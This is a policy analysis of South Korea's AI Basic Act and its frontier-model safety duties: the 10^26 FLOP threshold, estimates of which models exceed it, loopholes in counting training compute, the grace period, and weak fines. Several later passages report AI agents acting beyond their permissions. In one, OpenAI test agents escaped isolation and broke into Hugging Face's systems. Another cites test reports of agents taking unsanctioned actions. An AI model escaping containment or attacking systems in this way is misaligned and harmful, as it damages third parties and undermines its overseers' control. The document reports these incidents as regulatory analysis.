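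| Request | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the compute threshold | CCIA, BSA, ITIF | The ministry kept it |
| Apply the duties to models, not systems | CCIA, BSA | Still unresolved in August 2026, according to BSA |
| Exclude fine-tuned models | CCIA | The 2026 draft notice counts fine-tuning towards the total |
| Write all three conditions into the decree | CCIA | The final decree contains them |
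| Suspend Articles 31 to 36 | BSA | The articles took effect, with a grace period on fines |

CCIA's request about the three conditions is the only close match, and even that link is uncertain. CCIA wrote in October, but the November draft left the conditions where they were. CCIA's argument also differs from its suggested wording for Article 23, which would have had the notice set out the criteria. The same result could have come from the ordinary legal review that Korean government lawyers carry out before a decree reaches the Cabinet, since conditions that decide who has a legal duty normally belong in the decree.

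On 8 September the ministry promised a period without fines but left its length open. CCIA later asked for a moratorium on enforcement of at least six months and preferably a year, and in November the ministry announced at least one year. CCIA's request could therefore have influenced only the length of the grace period.

The ministry was already more lenient in one respect than its critics asked. BSA wanted a procedure for developers to submit test results and technical documents showing that their models posed no serious risk. Under the harm condition, a developer that concludes its model poses no serious risk does not have to file anything.

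Some changes went against what businesses wanted. The September draft let companies label AI-generated content with marks that only machines can read. In November the ministry added a duty to also tell users at least once. BSA asked the ministry to restore the old wording, but it did not. The ministry also shortened the time limit for reporting incidents, which no business group discussed here wanted. California's law, signed between the September draft and the January guidelines, has a 24-hour limit for imminent dangers. That may have influenced the ministry, though again the only evidence is the timing.

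The Ministry of Science and ICT's November draft also would have required a foreign company to appoint a domestic representative if it received a request for data after an incident involving its AI service, even if it met none of the three thresholds for revenue and users. This would have covered a laboratory with little revenue and few Korean users, but only after an incident. Cooley's account of the final rules lists only the three thresholds, so either the ministry dropped the fourth ground or Cooley left it out.

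Civil society's influence is harder to trace. Lee reports complaints about ineffective thresholds and the human rights commission's warning about loopholes, but the compute figure stayed the same and the extra conditions remained. Civil society groups took part in the consultations before September, so the first draft may already have included concessions to them. They would probably have welcomed the stricter labelling rule, though the ministry did not credit it to anyone.

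The most visible concessions concern high-impact AI. Under the November draft, a company that meets similar obligations in another law, such as the one on digital medical products, counts as having met those in the AI Basic Act. In January, according to SBS, officials went further and told reporters that a system is high-impact only if it works without human involvement. ZDNet Korea reported that this leaves out hiring and loan tools where a person makes the final decision. Companies got no comparable relief from Article 32 after September. That fits the view that the article's narrow reach protected it from being weakened, but the first draft had already left little to concede, which could also explain this.

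### Promotion, alignment or caution

The ministry's description of the November draft supports the promotional explanation. The ministry said it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating" and had kept to the minimum necessary requirements. That principle would explain why it chose the higher of two foreign thresholds and added conditions that exempt more systems. It explains less well the labelling change and the 24-hour limit, which both made the rules stricter while the same officials were promising restraint.

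Alignment with the United States explains the figure best, if only because the ministry cited it. It doesn't explain the two extra conditions, which have no American precedent, or why the ministry preferred the American figure. Jeon wrote that the government was watching the United States, the EU and Japan, and the EU's threshold was the one already in force in September 2025. Ryu's promise never to regulate first can't explain the choice either, because a Korean threshold of 10^25 would have come months after Europe's.

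American trade pressure may partly explain why the ministry chose a threshold of 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered more American models, so the ministry had a reason to choose the higher figure if it was worried about trade complaints. CCIA didn't make its complaint until October, after the figure was published in September, but American companies may have raised the same point privately before then.

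Of the explanations, technical caution has the weakest support in the published record. Officials could reasonably argue that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and that the decree should leave room for new criteria. But that uncertainty is at least as good a reason for a low threshold with light duties, which would have let the ministry see more models with little burden on developers. Caution about burdening companies too early also matters, though it is hard to distinguish from a wish to promote the industry.

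The number probably came from the American precedent. The emphasis on promotion probably led the ministry to choose it over the European number and to add two conditions that no foreign rule required. This second judgement rests on the ministry's stated priorities and the structure of the text, since no official has publicly explained the conditions in detail. The officials who could explain them attended the 70 or more meetings held before 8 September 2025, when the ministry settled on both the number and the idea of adding conditions.

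## Whether any AI system meets the threshold

When the ministry first published its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, at least one company had probably already trained a model with several times that much computation. Four months later, officials announced that Article 32 applied to no AI system in the world. A model above the threshold can still fall outside Article 32 because the decree has two further conditions, but the officials did not explain how they reached their conclusion.

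### What officials claimed in January

Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man told reporters on 20 January 2026 that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to ZDNet Korea. SBS covered the same briefing and reported that in effect no model had yet reached the standard.

Kim's claim concerns all the criteria together, so it would hold even if many models had passed the compute threshold but failed another condition. The SBS version is close to a claim about compute alone. Vice-minister Ryu's remark that no superintelligent AI of around 10^26 FLOP existed could mean that no system had used that much compute, or that none of the systems that had was superintelligent. The second statement is probably true, but the decree does not mention superintelligence.

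None of these accounts names the condition that the largest models failed, so readers can only test the claim one condition at a time.

### The outside estimates

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute in the United States, is the main public source of estimates of how much computation AI developers use. In its data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, eleven months before Kim's briefing.

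A claim that no model had passed 10^26 would have been reasonable a little earlier. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found no known model above that level on Epoch's list as of 30 December 2024, four days after the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Officials may have kept repeating a claim that was true when they began preparing the decree.

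Epoch grades its estimates by how much evidence supports them. The table sets some of them against the Korean threshold.

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 5 | Grok 3's known resources, plus assumptions about scaling up |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | Outside estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 | "Speculative"; probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
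| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5 × 10^25 | 0.5 | "Speculative" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.34 | "Low-precision"; between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0.25 | "High-precision"; from parameter count and dataset size |

Computing time gives a rough check on the Grok 4 figure. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training, so the chips could have done at most 8.9 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's total implies that they ran at a little over half of their peak speed. At a more cautious 35 percent, the total would be 3.1 × 10^26, still three times the threshold. Grok 4 would fall below 10^26 only if the chips ran at less than about 11 percent of peak speed.

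The chip-hours are an estimate, and xAI could correct them. But only a very large error would put Grok 4 below the threshold, so it is strong evidence that at least one model had passed the threshold before the Act took effect. Claude Opus 4 is much weaker evidence because the threshold lies in the middle of its estimated range. Epoch had no direct figure for that model, so it reasoned from the likely size of an earlier Anthropic model and from the comparison with Grok 3.

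In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI's site still listed it as the largest known training run. Epoch finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The most likely reason Grok 4 still led the list is that developers had stopped giving outsiders enough information to estimate the compute of newer models. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, when the minimum grace period ends, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

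### Which operations count

The ministry could dispute these totals by counting operations differently. Developers may leave out some operations depending on whether they make a "substantial contribution", but the draft safety notice does not define that term. The missing definition matters more as developers move work out of the main training run.

Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it used 14.4 percent as much computation as the original training. They recommended that US regulators count fine-tuning computation only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original. The Korean draft is stricter and counts all of it, but a developer could use their finding to argue that a smaller amount contributes nothing substantial. If a firm used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and 10^25 for fine-tuning,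 the total would be 1.05 × 10^26. Fine-tuning would be about 10.5 percent of the original computation, and excluding it would take the model below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning creates a larger problem. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing attempts, most of which may fail. All of these attempts are plainly related to training, but a developer could claim that the failed ones did not improve the model. The ministry would have good grounds to reject this claim, because the method depends on comparing failures with successes.

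Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text or other material that an existing model generated. The draft mentions data preparation, but it is unclear whether that covers the operations an older model used to generate the data. A company could argue that those operations do not count because it ran the older model as an ordinary product and later reused the output.

The biggest gap concerns parent models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos examine this and related ways of reusing a model, and recommend that regulators adjust for computation savings of up to about tenfold. If a student takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the ministry counts only that training, the student is well below the Korean threshold. With the full tenfold adjustment, it would count as 4 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed the threshold. The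 draft could in principle cover the teacher's operations as computation related to the student's training, but a developer would surely object to counting them a second time.

Training totals also exclude the compute a model uses when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more than the optimal amount of compute for answering usually reduces the training compute needed about a hundredfold. A developer that uses much more compute for answers could therefore get strong performance from a model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

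Nearly all of these doubts are reasons the official total for a capable model would be too low, so they do little to support a claim that no model had reached the threshold. The exclusions could bring a model near the threshold, such as Claude Opus 4, below it. To get Grok 4 below the threshold, xAI would have to exclude four-fifths of the model's estimated total.

### How the claim could still be right

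The ministry's position is easier to defend under the decree's other two conditions. Grok 3 was almost a year old at the time of the briefing, and its developer had replaced it. Because the draft test for "state-of-the-art" compared a system with others in use at the time, the ministry could fairly have said that Grok 3 no longer qualified. That argument is harder to make for Grok 4, which was about six months old.

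The condition of wide and serious harm can exclude every AI system if officials read it narrowly enough. Ryu wrote that the trust provisions were designed to operate only where people's lives and basic rights might be infringed. If officials shared his view of the safety duty and took the harm condition to require something close to superintelligence, Kim's statement was consistent with Epoch's figures. But that test is much stricter than the decree's, which requires a risk and doesn't say how intelligent the system must be.

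A simpler explanation is that the ministry may not have known the totals, and may have treated the lack of an official figure as meaning that no model met the threshold. Kim was trying that day to calm companies worried about excessive regulation, and saying that no model qualified was more reassuring than saying that one or two might, depending on what developers reported.

Evidence about harm grew during 2026, which makes the narrow reading harder to defend. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. According to 세계일보, the United States also restricted access to Mythos,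 Anthropic's most capable model, after judging it a strategic weapon. It would be odd for Korean officials to find that such a model poses no risk of serious harm, but they could more plausibly say that a model Koreans cannot use has little effect on Korea.

### No known verdict on the models of 2026

The ministry does not seem to have said since January whether any particular model qualifies. It had an obvious opportunity in September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and some commentators called it the first artificial general intelligence. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, responded on 16 September with a post about the pace of development. Bae wrote that slowing down is quite different for a country that is still catching up than for a leading one. He wanted Korea to accelerate AI research and use while keeping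 effective brakes.

Astra would have been a natural test of the limits set by Article 32's conditions. It very probably counts as state-of-the-art, but OpenAI is among the developers whose training compute outsiders have to estimate, and the harm condition requires a judgement that the ministry has not yet explained for any system.

The Act lets an operator request the ministry's view on whether a system is high-impact, the other regulated class. 서울신문 reported in September that the ministry had received only about ten such requests. Article 32 has no comparable procedure, but the ministry could still voluntarily publish its reasoning about well-known models. Developers would learn more about the harm condition from a page or two on Grok 4 than from the present text.

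### Who could establish a closed model's total

The developer knows best whether its system meets the threshold, because it has the hardware logs, the list of abandoned runs and the details of its reinforcement learning. It is also the first to decide whether the system qualifies, and it faces no consequences for deciding that it doesn't unless someone challenges the decision.

Kim's statement made it easier for a developer to answer "no". A foreign developer that filed nothing in 2026 can point out that the supervising ministry had publicly said no model in the world met the criteria. Korean administrative law protects people, within limits, when they rely on an authority's stated position. A general remark to reporters would only weakly support this defence, especially for a model released later, but it would embarrass the ministry in any dispute about the first months.

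The ministry could ask a developer's domestic representative for the total training compute, or use its investigation powers under Article 40, which it has largely set aside during the grace period. It would then have to assess records held abroad. Without the logs, officials could check whether the reported total is consistent with the developer's chips, spending and training time, much as Epoch does, but they could not easily show that the developer had left out a particular training run.

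Other governments may have information that would help determine whether any system meets the threshold. Providers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, but a notification alone does not show whether the model has also passed the Korean figure. California's law is more useful because it uses the same figure as Korea's. A company that accepts that the California law's duties apply to it is acknowledging that it has trained, or begun to train, at least one model of that size. It doesn't have to name the model publicly, but the ministry would at least know which companies to ask.

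Outside researchers can narrow the range further using the number of parameters and the size of the training data where a developer publishes them, its remarks about cost, or its known hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A company's capacity limits what it could have trained, but doesn't show how the company divided its chips among models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that the institute depends on information that companies and researchers make public.

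Schwab and colleagues used published estimates of training compute to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer, and placed France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold. Such estimates are good enough for some official purposes, such as sending a developer a letter, but a corrective order would need firmer evidence. A company fined based on an estimate marked "speculative" would have a strong case in court.

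The ministry has accepted Epoch as an authority. On 11 August 2026 it announced that four Korean models had entered Epoch's list of notable models and presented this as proof of global competitiveness, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). Choosing notable models is a different task from estimating compute, so the ministry need not accept all of Epoch's numbers, but dismissing its estimates for xAI would be awkward.

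Kim Sung-won's amendment would avoid much of this trouble by letting the state designate dangerous models without counting their training computation. The state would still need evidence of danger, but tests of a released model can provide it without the developer's training logs.

### What Korean chips can train

The four Korean models come from a state-backed competition to build domestic foundation models, which are general models that other products can build on. They are Motif-3 by Motif Technologies, K-EXAONE 2.0 by LG AI Research, A.X K2 by SK Telecom and Solar Open2 250B by Upstage. The government supplies the teams with chips, so the number of chips gives a rough limit on what each can train with public support:

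operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. On 16 July 2026, 세계일보 reported Bae's figure of about 735 chips per company, measured in Nvidia's B200, up from 500. Suppose a team puts all 735 into one training run for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, at a peak of 5 × 10^15 operations per second and 35 percent utilisation:

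735 × (5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

That total is a tenth of the Korean threshold, and it assumes a generous peak speed, the one for 8-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format used above for the H100, a B200 reaches roughly half that speed, which lowers the total to about 5 × 10^24. With the old allocation of 500 chips, the total is only 6.8 × 10^24 even at the 8-bit speed. The calculation leaves out any chips the companies add themselves.

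Upstage's model can be used as a rough cross-check. If "250B" in its name means 250 billion parameters and all of them were active for every token, training would pass 10^26 FLOP only after about 67 trillion tokens, four and a half times the number DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. If only some of the parameters were active for each token, as in DeepSeek-V3, passing 10^26 FLOP would take even more tokens.

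Bae wants far more hardware, and said on 20 July that building a frontier model would take 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, at about 3.5 trillion won, according to 아시아투데이. Nvidia's headline speeds depend on the number format, so the speed each chip would need is a more useful figure. If 10,000 chips run for 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, each needs a peak speed of about 3.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the run to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is below the generous figure for the B200 and about one and a half times its 16-bit speed.

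| Chips | Peak speed per chip | Total in 90 days | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 735 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 735 | 5 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 33 |

The Vera Rubin chips are newer than the B200, so the last two rows are more likely to describe Bae's cluster. Even in the third row, a developer would pass the threshold in less than five months. Lower utilisation would lengthen these times. Reinforcement learning usually keeps chips less busy than the main training run, and at 20 percent utilisation the 66 days would become about 116.

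The competition could also concentrate the existing chips, because the government plans to eliminate teams every six months until 2027. If a single winner received all four allocations, it would have 2,940 chips and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 225 days on the generous assumption, or 450 days at 16-bit speed. A company might prefer to train several smaller models in that time.

### Foreign firms now, Korean projects later

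According to the available estimates, every model above the threshold comes from abroad. If the ministry accepted that one of them met all three conditions, Article 32 would at first apply only to foreign developers. The best-documented case is American, which partly supports CCIA's complaint that the burden would fall on US companies. Korean models are below the threshold because Korean teams have had far fewer chips, so this advantage for Korean developers would end once one of them got a large cluster.

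A Korean model trained on 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would probably pass the compute threshold. Minister Bae told the president in July that Korea could build a model of Mythos's class if it had about 10,000 chips. Such a model would be state-of-the-art almost by definition and would have the abilities that led Washington to restrict Mythos, so the ministry would find it hard to deny that the model met the other two conditions. The ministry could hardly request funding for the model because of its power and then exempt it from Article 32 as harmless.

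The January claim is useful evidence for the view that support for industry weakens the safety duties, since that view predicts that the ministry will read the conditions so that no real system qualifies. The evidence would be stronger if the ministry had given its reasons and they were poor. But lack of information explains the claim about as well as leniency does. A ministry with little experience of frontier models could have made the same mistake under a law that did nothing to support industry.

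On the protective view, the ministry will apply the duties when a system first qualifies, but there is no evidence that it has done so. Defenders of this view can argue that keeping the duties is little burden because they won't affect Korean firms until those firms have large clusters, and that the rules will already be in place when domestic developers need them. That defence works only if the ministry first gains experience by applying the duties to foreign models. Otherwise, the first system it regulates under Article 32 could be one that the government funded.

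Foreign models will probably force the decision sooner. In July Bae was still trying to persuade the budget authorities to pay for the 10,000 chips, and a Korean team would then need months to install them and train a model. Epoch projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by then. The ministry could reasonably find many of them out of date or harmless, but it would need to give reasons for each of the most advanced ones, and it has not yet done so for any.

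## What the grace period and the small fines leave in force

If the ministry decides that one of the largest models meets all three conditions and its developer has filed nothing, officials can fine the developer only after investigating and ordering it to correct the failure, and only if it ignores that order. The ministry has said that it will not begin such investigations until at least 22 January 2027, except in rare cases.

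### From investigation to fine

Under Article 40, the ministry may investigate when it suspects a violation or somebody reports one (Cho 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*). It can request documents and inspect the company's premises. If it establishes a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. *The Basic AI Act*, Venture Square's guide for start-ups, treats this order as the general remedy for breaches of duty, and the fine of up to 30 million won as the penalty for disobeying it.

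Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that can be fined under Article 43: failing to give users advance notice of AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and failing to comply with a corrective order. Choi gives the same list. Only the first two can be fined without a prior order. Breaches of Article 32 are not on the list, so the ministry cannot fine a developer directly for skipping a risk assessment or filing no results.

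| Breach | What the ministry can do first | When it can fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product uses AI | Fine | At once |
| No domestic representative | Fine | At once |
| No label on AI-generated content | Corrective order | After the company ignores the order |
| Missing safeguards for high-impact AI | Corrective order | After the company ignores the order |
| No risk assessment or filing under Article 32 | Corrective order | After the company ignores the order |

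The first four rows follow Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), which lists the sanctions for each duty but mentions none for Article 32. The Korea Herald reported in January that companies are fined only if they ignore an order, which is true of the frontier safety duties but not of the duties in the first two rows.

Cho reports that officials expect the rule on representatives to apply to a handful of large foreign companies, such as Google and OpenAI. Oddly, the ministry could immediately fine such a company for not naming a representative to submit its safety results, but not for failing to produce those results.

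A developer can therefore skip the assessment without risking a fine, as long as it carries it out if ordered to. The threat of a fine discourages developers from defying an order, but not from neglecting the assessment until an order arrives.

Cho also writes that companies may face fines for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. Refusal is not one of the three breaches, so the ministry would probably have to turn its request into an order before it could fine a company. But it can issue an order only after finding a violation, and for Article 32 the proof may be in the documents the company is withholding, such as its training logs. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by letting the European Commission fine a provider for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, whatever the documents would have shown.

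A fine is also easier to suspend than an order. Under Korea's general statute on administrative fines, a company that objects within 60 days suspends the fine and sends the case to a court. A company that sues over a corrective order normally has to obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

A foreign laboratory with too little revenue and too few Korean users to need a representative could still be required to appoint one. According to Shin & Kim's account of the final decree, a foreign company must also appoint a representative if the ministry has fined it for violating a corrective order, a ground that Cooley's list omits. A small laboratory could thus ignore an order, be fined, fail to appoint a representative and be fined again. The two fines together could not exceed 60 million won, and the ministry would first have to deliver the order to a company with no one in Korea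 to receive it.

### A promise about enforcement

The EU changed its law this year to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. Companies have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, depending on the type of system (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*). Korea's Assembly left the dates in the Act unchanged, and companies received only the ministry's promise about how it will use its own powers, for which Shin & Kim cite two ministry press releases.

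In 2025 the ministry promised only to suspend fines during the grace period. By January 2026, when the Act took effect, it had extended the suspension to fact-finding investigations, and Shin & Kim count corrective orders as suspended too.

The pause in investigations matters more for Article 32 than for any other duty, because people outside a developer cannot see whether it has assessed its model. Anyone can see that a chatbot has no AI notice or a video has no label, so the ministry can find out about many such breaches without an investigation and phone the company.

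The ministry's reason for the grace period also fits Article 32 poorly. It wanted to reduce confusion among businesses and give them time to prepare, but it said at the same briefing that no system in the world met the conditions. By its own count, it could have left the frontier safety duties out of the grace period without burdening any company. Including them was harmless only if that count was right, and the outside estimates for xAI's models give good reason to doubt it.

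The EU also began with a year without fines for providers of general-purpose models. Their duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine them only from 2 August 2026. The EU's legislators wrote that date into the law, and the power began on schedule. The Korean ministry, by contrast, can end or lengthen its grace period with another announcement.

Officials said in January that they might extend the period depending on how international standards and market conditions evolve, according to The Korea Herald. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, still described it as "at least one year" in a column on 31 August 2026 (정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*). A company planning for 2027 therefore knows the date before which the ministry should not act, but not when it will start.

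By the ministry's own criterion, the case for extending the grace period is much weaker for Article 32 than for high-impact AI. Europe has delayed its rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which largely match Korea's high-impact fields. But rules for the most powerful models are now in operation in both California, where the law took effect in January, and Europe, where the Commission gained the power to fine in August. The ministry could extend the period for high-impact AI and end it for Article 32 on 22 January 2027. Extending it for everything would be strong evidence that the ministry puts growth before the safety duties.

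The published accounts differ on when the exceptions apply. Shin & Kim write that during the grace period the ministry will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Cho writes that investigations stop for the year and that, even afterwards, officials will keep enforcement to a minimum and reserve it for serious social harm of the same kind. Both accounts may be accurate. If Cho's is, the end of the grace period will change little for Article 32, because the ministry would investigate only after the harm that the duty is meant to prevent had happened.

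Lee's column is about high-impact AI, but its main legal point, that the government has deferred the sanction and left the obligation in force, applies to every duty in the Act. The ministry's promise does not bind anyone else, so a customer can still write compliance with Article 32 into a contract, and a victim suing for damages can still cite a missing risk assessment as evidence of negligence. Lee advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's own assessment and supporting documents. A Korean bank or hospital that followed this advice could learn more about a frontier model than the ministry will during the grace period.

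### What 30 million won is worth

A developer with global revenue of 1 trillion won a year could file its safety results ten months late without paying a fine. If its model qualifies on 1 March 2026, the results are due by 1 June under the guidelines. If it files nothing and the grace period ends on 22 January 2027, the ministry could request documents the following week, find a violation in February and order the company to file by 31 March. The company would avoid a fine by filing on that day.

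If it refuses, the maximum fine is 30 million won:

30 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.00003, or 0.003 percent of annual revenue

The company earns that much in about sixteen minutes. At two dollars per chip-hour, the same amount would rent 10,000 chips for about an hour.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For this company | Ignored order needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 32 | 30 million won | 30 million won (0.003%) | Yes |
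| California's SB 53 | 1 million US dollars per violation | About 1.5 billion won (0.15%) | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more | 30 billion won (3%) | No |

For developers of the largest models, the EU's 3 percent rate is the right comparison for Korea's fines. Choi uses the EU's top rate of 7 percent, which is for prohibited practices. For this company, a 3 percent fine would be a thousand times the Korean maximum.

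California's penalty is also small by European standards. It applies to large developers, those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, including this one. The main difference from Korea is that the state's attorney general can sue a developer over an unreported incident or an unpublished safety framework without first ordering it to comply. California can therefore penalize a developer for filing late.

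The Korean ministry could presumably repeat its order and fine the company again. If a proper assessment cost 500 million won, mostly in specialists' salaries, the company would have to ignore seventeen orders before its fines exceeded the cost of complying. At one order a month, that would take almost a year and a half.

Larger penalties are common elsewhere in Korean law. The AI Basic Act uses only the *gwataeryo* (과태료), a fine with a fixed ceiling for breaching an administrative duty. Other statutes also allow a *gwajinggeum* (과징금), a penalty that regulators often calculate from revenue. In 2022 the privacy regulator imposed penalties of about 100 billion won on two online platforms that had not obtained valid consent for targeted advertising (Chung, Han and colleagues, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025). That is more than 3,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. The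 government has also announced plans for penalties of up to 10 percent of revenue after serious security incidents (Hwawoo, *2026년 기업보안의 핵심 키워드는 '자율형 AI 대응'과 '이사회 책임 강화'*, 2026).

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the Act's enforcement approach moderate, but next to these figures it looks very mild. Legislators chose to make it mild, since they clearly know how to write a penalty that a large company would notice. A developer whose frontier model leaked Koreans' personal data could still have to pay a great deal, but under privacy law.

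### What happened when AI had to be stopped

The ministry has promised not to conduct investigations under the Act in 2026, except in exceptional cases. An incident in July shows that the reported exceptions would cover little.

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems, with reduced safeguards, when some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it while still unable to tell who was behind it. Only four days later did OpenAI establish that its own agents were responsible. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, stresses that a private firm's own defences stopped the intrusion, not any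 law on AI.

This is close to the loss of control that Korean legislators had in mind when they wrote Article 32, but a Korean investigation would have faced several obstacles. The agents were part of an internal test, which Article 32 may not cover. The ministry had not said whether any OpenAI model met the three conditions, and the 24-hour reporting deadline was not yet binding. Nobody died, and a break-in at a technology company is not obviously a serious violation of human rights, so the case would probably not have qualified as an exception to the grace period.

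If the notice had been in force and the models had been covered, the reporting duty would have helped somewhat. The 24 hours for reporting start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI would have argued that it became aware only when it traced the attack, so the ministry would have received the first report about five days after Hugging Face stopped the attack. That would have been too late to help contain it, but early enough to question OpenAI while its records were fresh.

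On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the jailbreak that had prompted the order. Users in Korea thus lost access to a frontier model for almost three weeks because of a US export-control order rather than an action by their own government.

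The Korean minister's order would have far less force. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes a power to issue suspension or corrective orders, but these orders are meant to end a violation, and releasing a model before filing does not violate Article 32. The minister could order a developer to carry out its assessment, and might argue that offering an unassessed model is itself the violation, but the developer would have a strong counterargument. Perez finds an explicit provision for emergency shutdown in a different Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization.

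### Pressure without a fine

The best argument that the small size of the fines need not matter is that large companies rarely defy a regulator openly over such sums. In November 2024 the same ministry fined Meta 5 million won, about 3,400 US dollars, for failing to report an Instagram outage that March, the first enforcement action under new disaster management rules (Ko, Kim et al., 2025, *TMT 2025*). The sum was trivial for Meta, but the ministry gained a public finding against a global company and warned others that it would enforce the reporting duty.

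A corrective order under Article 40 could work the same way. A developer that wants to sell to Korean banks and hospitals would not like to explain to them why it was ignoring the order, and its contracts may require it to comply with local law. The European Commission or California's attorney general might well also ask the developer about a model that Korea found it had never properly assessed, and their penalties are larger.

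The comparison with Meta is limited because the ministry could fine Meta directly for not reporting, which it cannot do under Article 32, and because millions of people had noticed the outage. A developer's failure to assess a model is not visible in that way. It can damage the developer's reputation only if people find out about it, and developers need not publish their safety results. The ban on leaking confidential business information may also lead a cautious ministry to say little even about cases it knows of.

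Public procurement offers a more reliable incentive, though it does not yet cover this duty. Shin & Kim explain that government bodies must give priority to high-impact AI products whose makers have assessed their effects on basic rights. Shin & Kim also reported in May that the government planned a scheme, due to start on 21 July 2026, to confirm which AI products deserve priority in public purchasing. If officials made a complete Article 32 filing a condition for frontier models in that scheme, developers who did not file would lose sales without anyone needing to investigate them. Because the sanction would be the loss of a benefit, it would also suit a law that mainly promotes industry. But the condition would have no effect on a laboratory that does not sell to the Korean state.

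All these forms of pressure depend on the ministry learning that something is wrong. While it is not investigating, it has to rely on foreign regulators, journalists, victims, employees whom the Act does not protect, and above all the developer itself. A final safety notice would help by requiring developers to report incidents within 24 hours. The grace period and the delay to the notice make each other worse, because the ministry is neither looking for breaches nor yet requiring companies to report incidents.

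The ministry could fix part of this without action by the Assembly or fines. It could adopt the notice, state that investigations under Article 32 will resume on 22 January 2027, and ask every company that accepts California's duties whether it has a model above 10^26 FLOP. Companies would then lose the excuse that nobody had asked, though they could still refuse to answer.

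## Whether the ministry that promotes AI can also police it

The ministry will decide when the grace period ends, what the final safety notice requires and whether a model falls under Article 32. It also buys chips for Korean AI developers, chooses which developers may use them, and plans to invest trillions of won in a frontier model. Within a few years it may have to decide whether to act against a developer that the state partly owns.

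The ministry would deal with such a model in both roles from start to finish.

| Stage | As promoter | As supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chooses developers and supplies chips | Decides which operations count towards the threshold |
| After training | Scores the model against its rivals | Receives the risk assessment and judges whether Article 32 applies |
| After release | Brings the model into public services | Can order the developer to correct a violation |
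| After an accident | Answers to the Assembly for the money | Receives the incident report and decides whether to investigate or fine |

No Korean system is near the threshold yet, so the ministry has not had to choose between these roles under Article 32. How hard the choice becomes depends largely on how much the state has at stake.

### The state's stake in Korean models

The older programme is the sovereign foundation-model project, in which four teams compete for state chips. It is meant to give public services and Korean industry an alternative to foreign models. Only two teams will remain after the third evaluation, due early in 2027.

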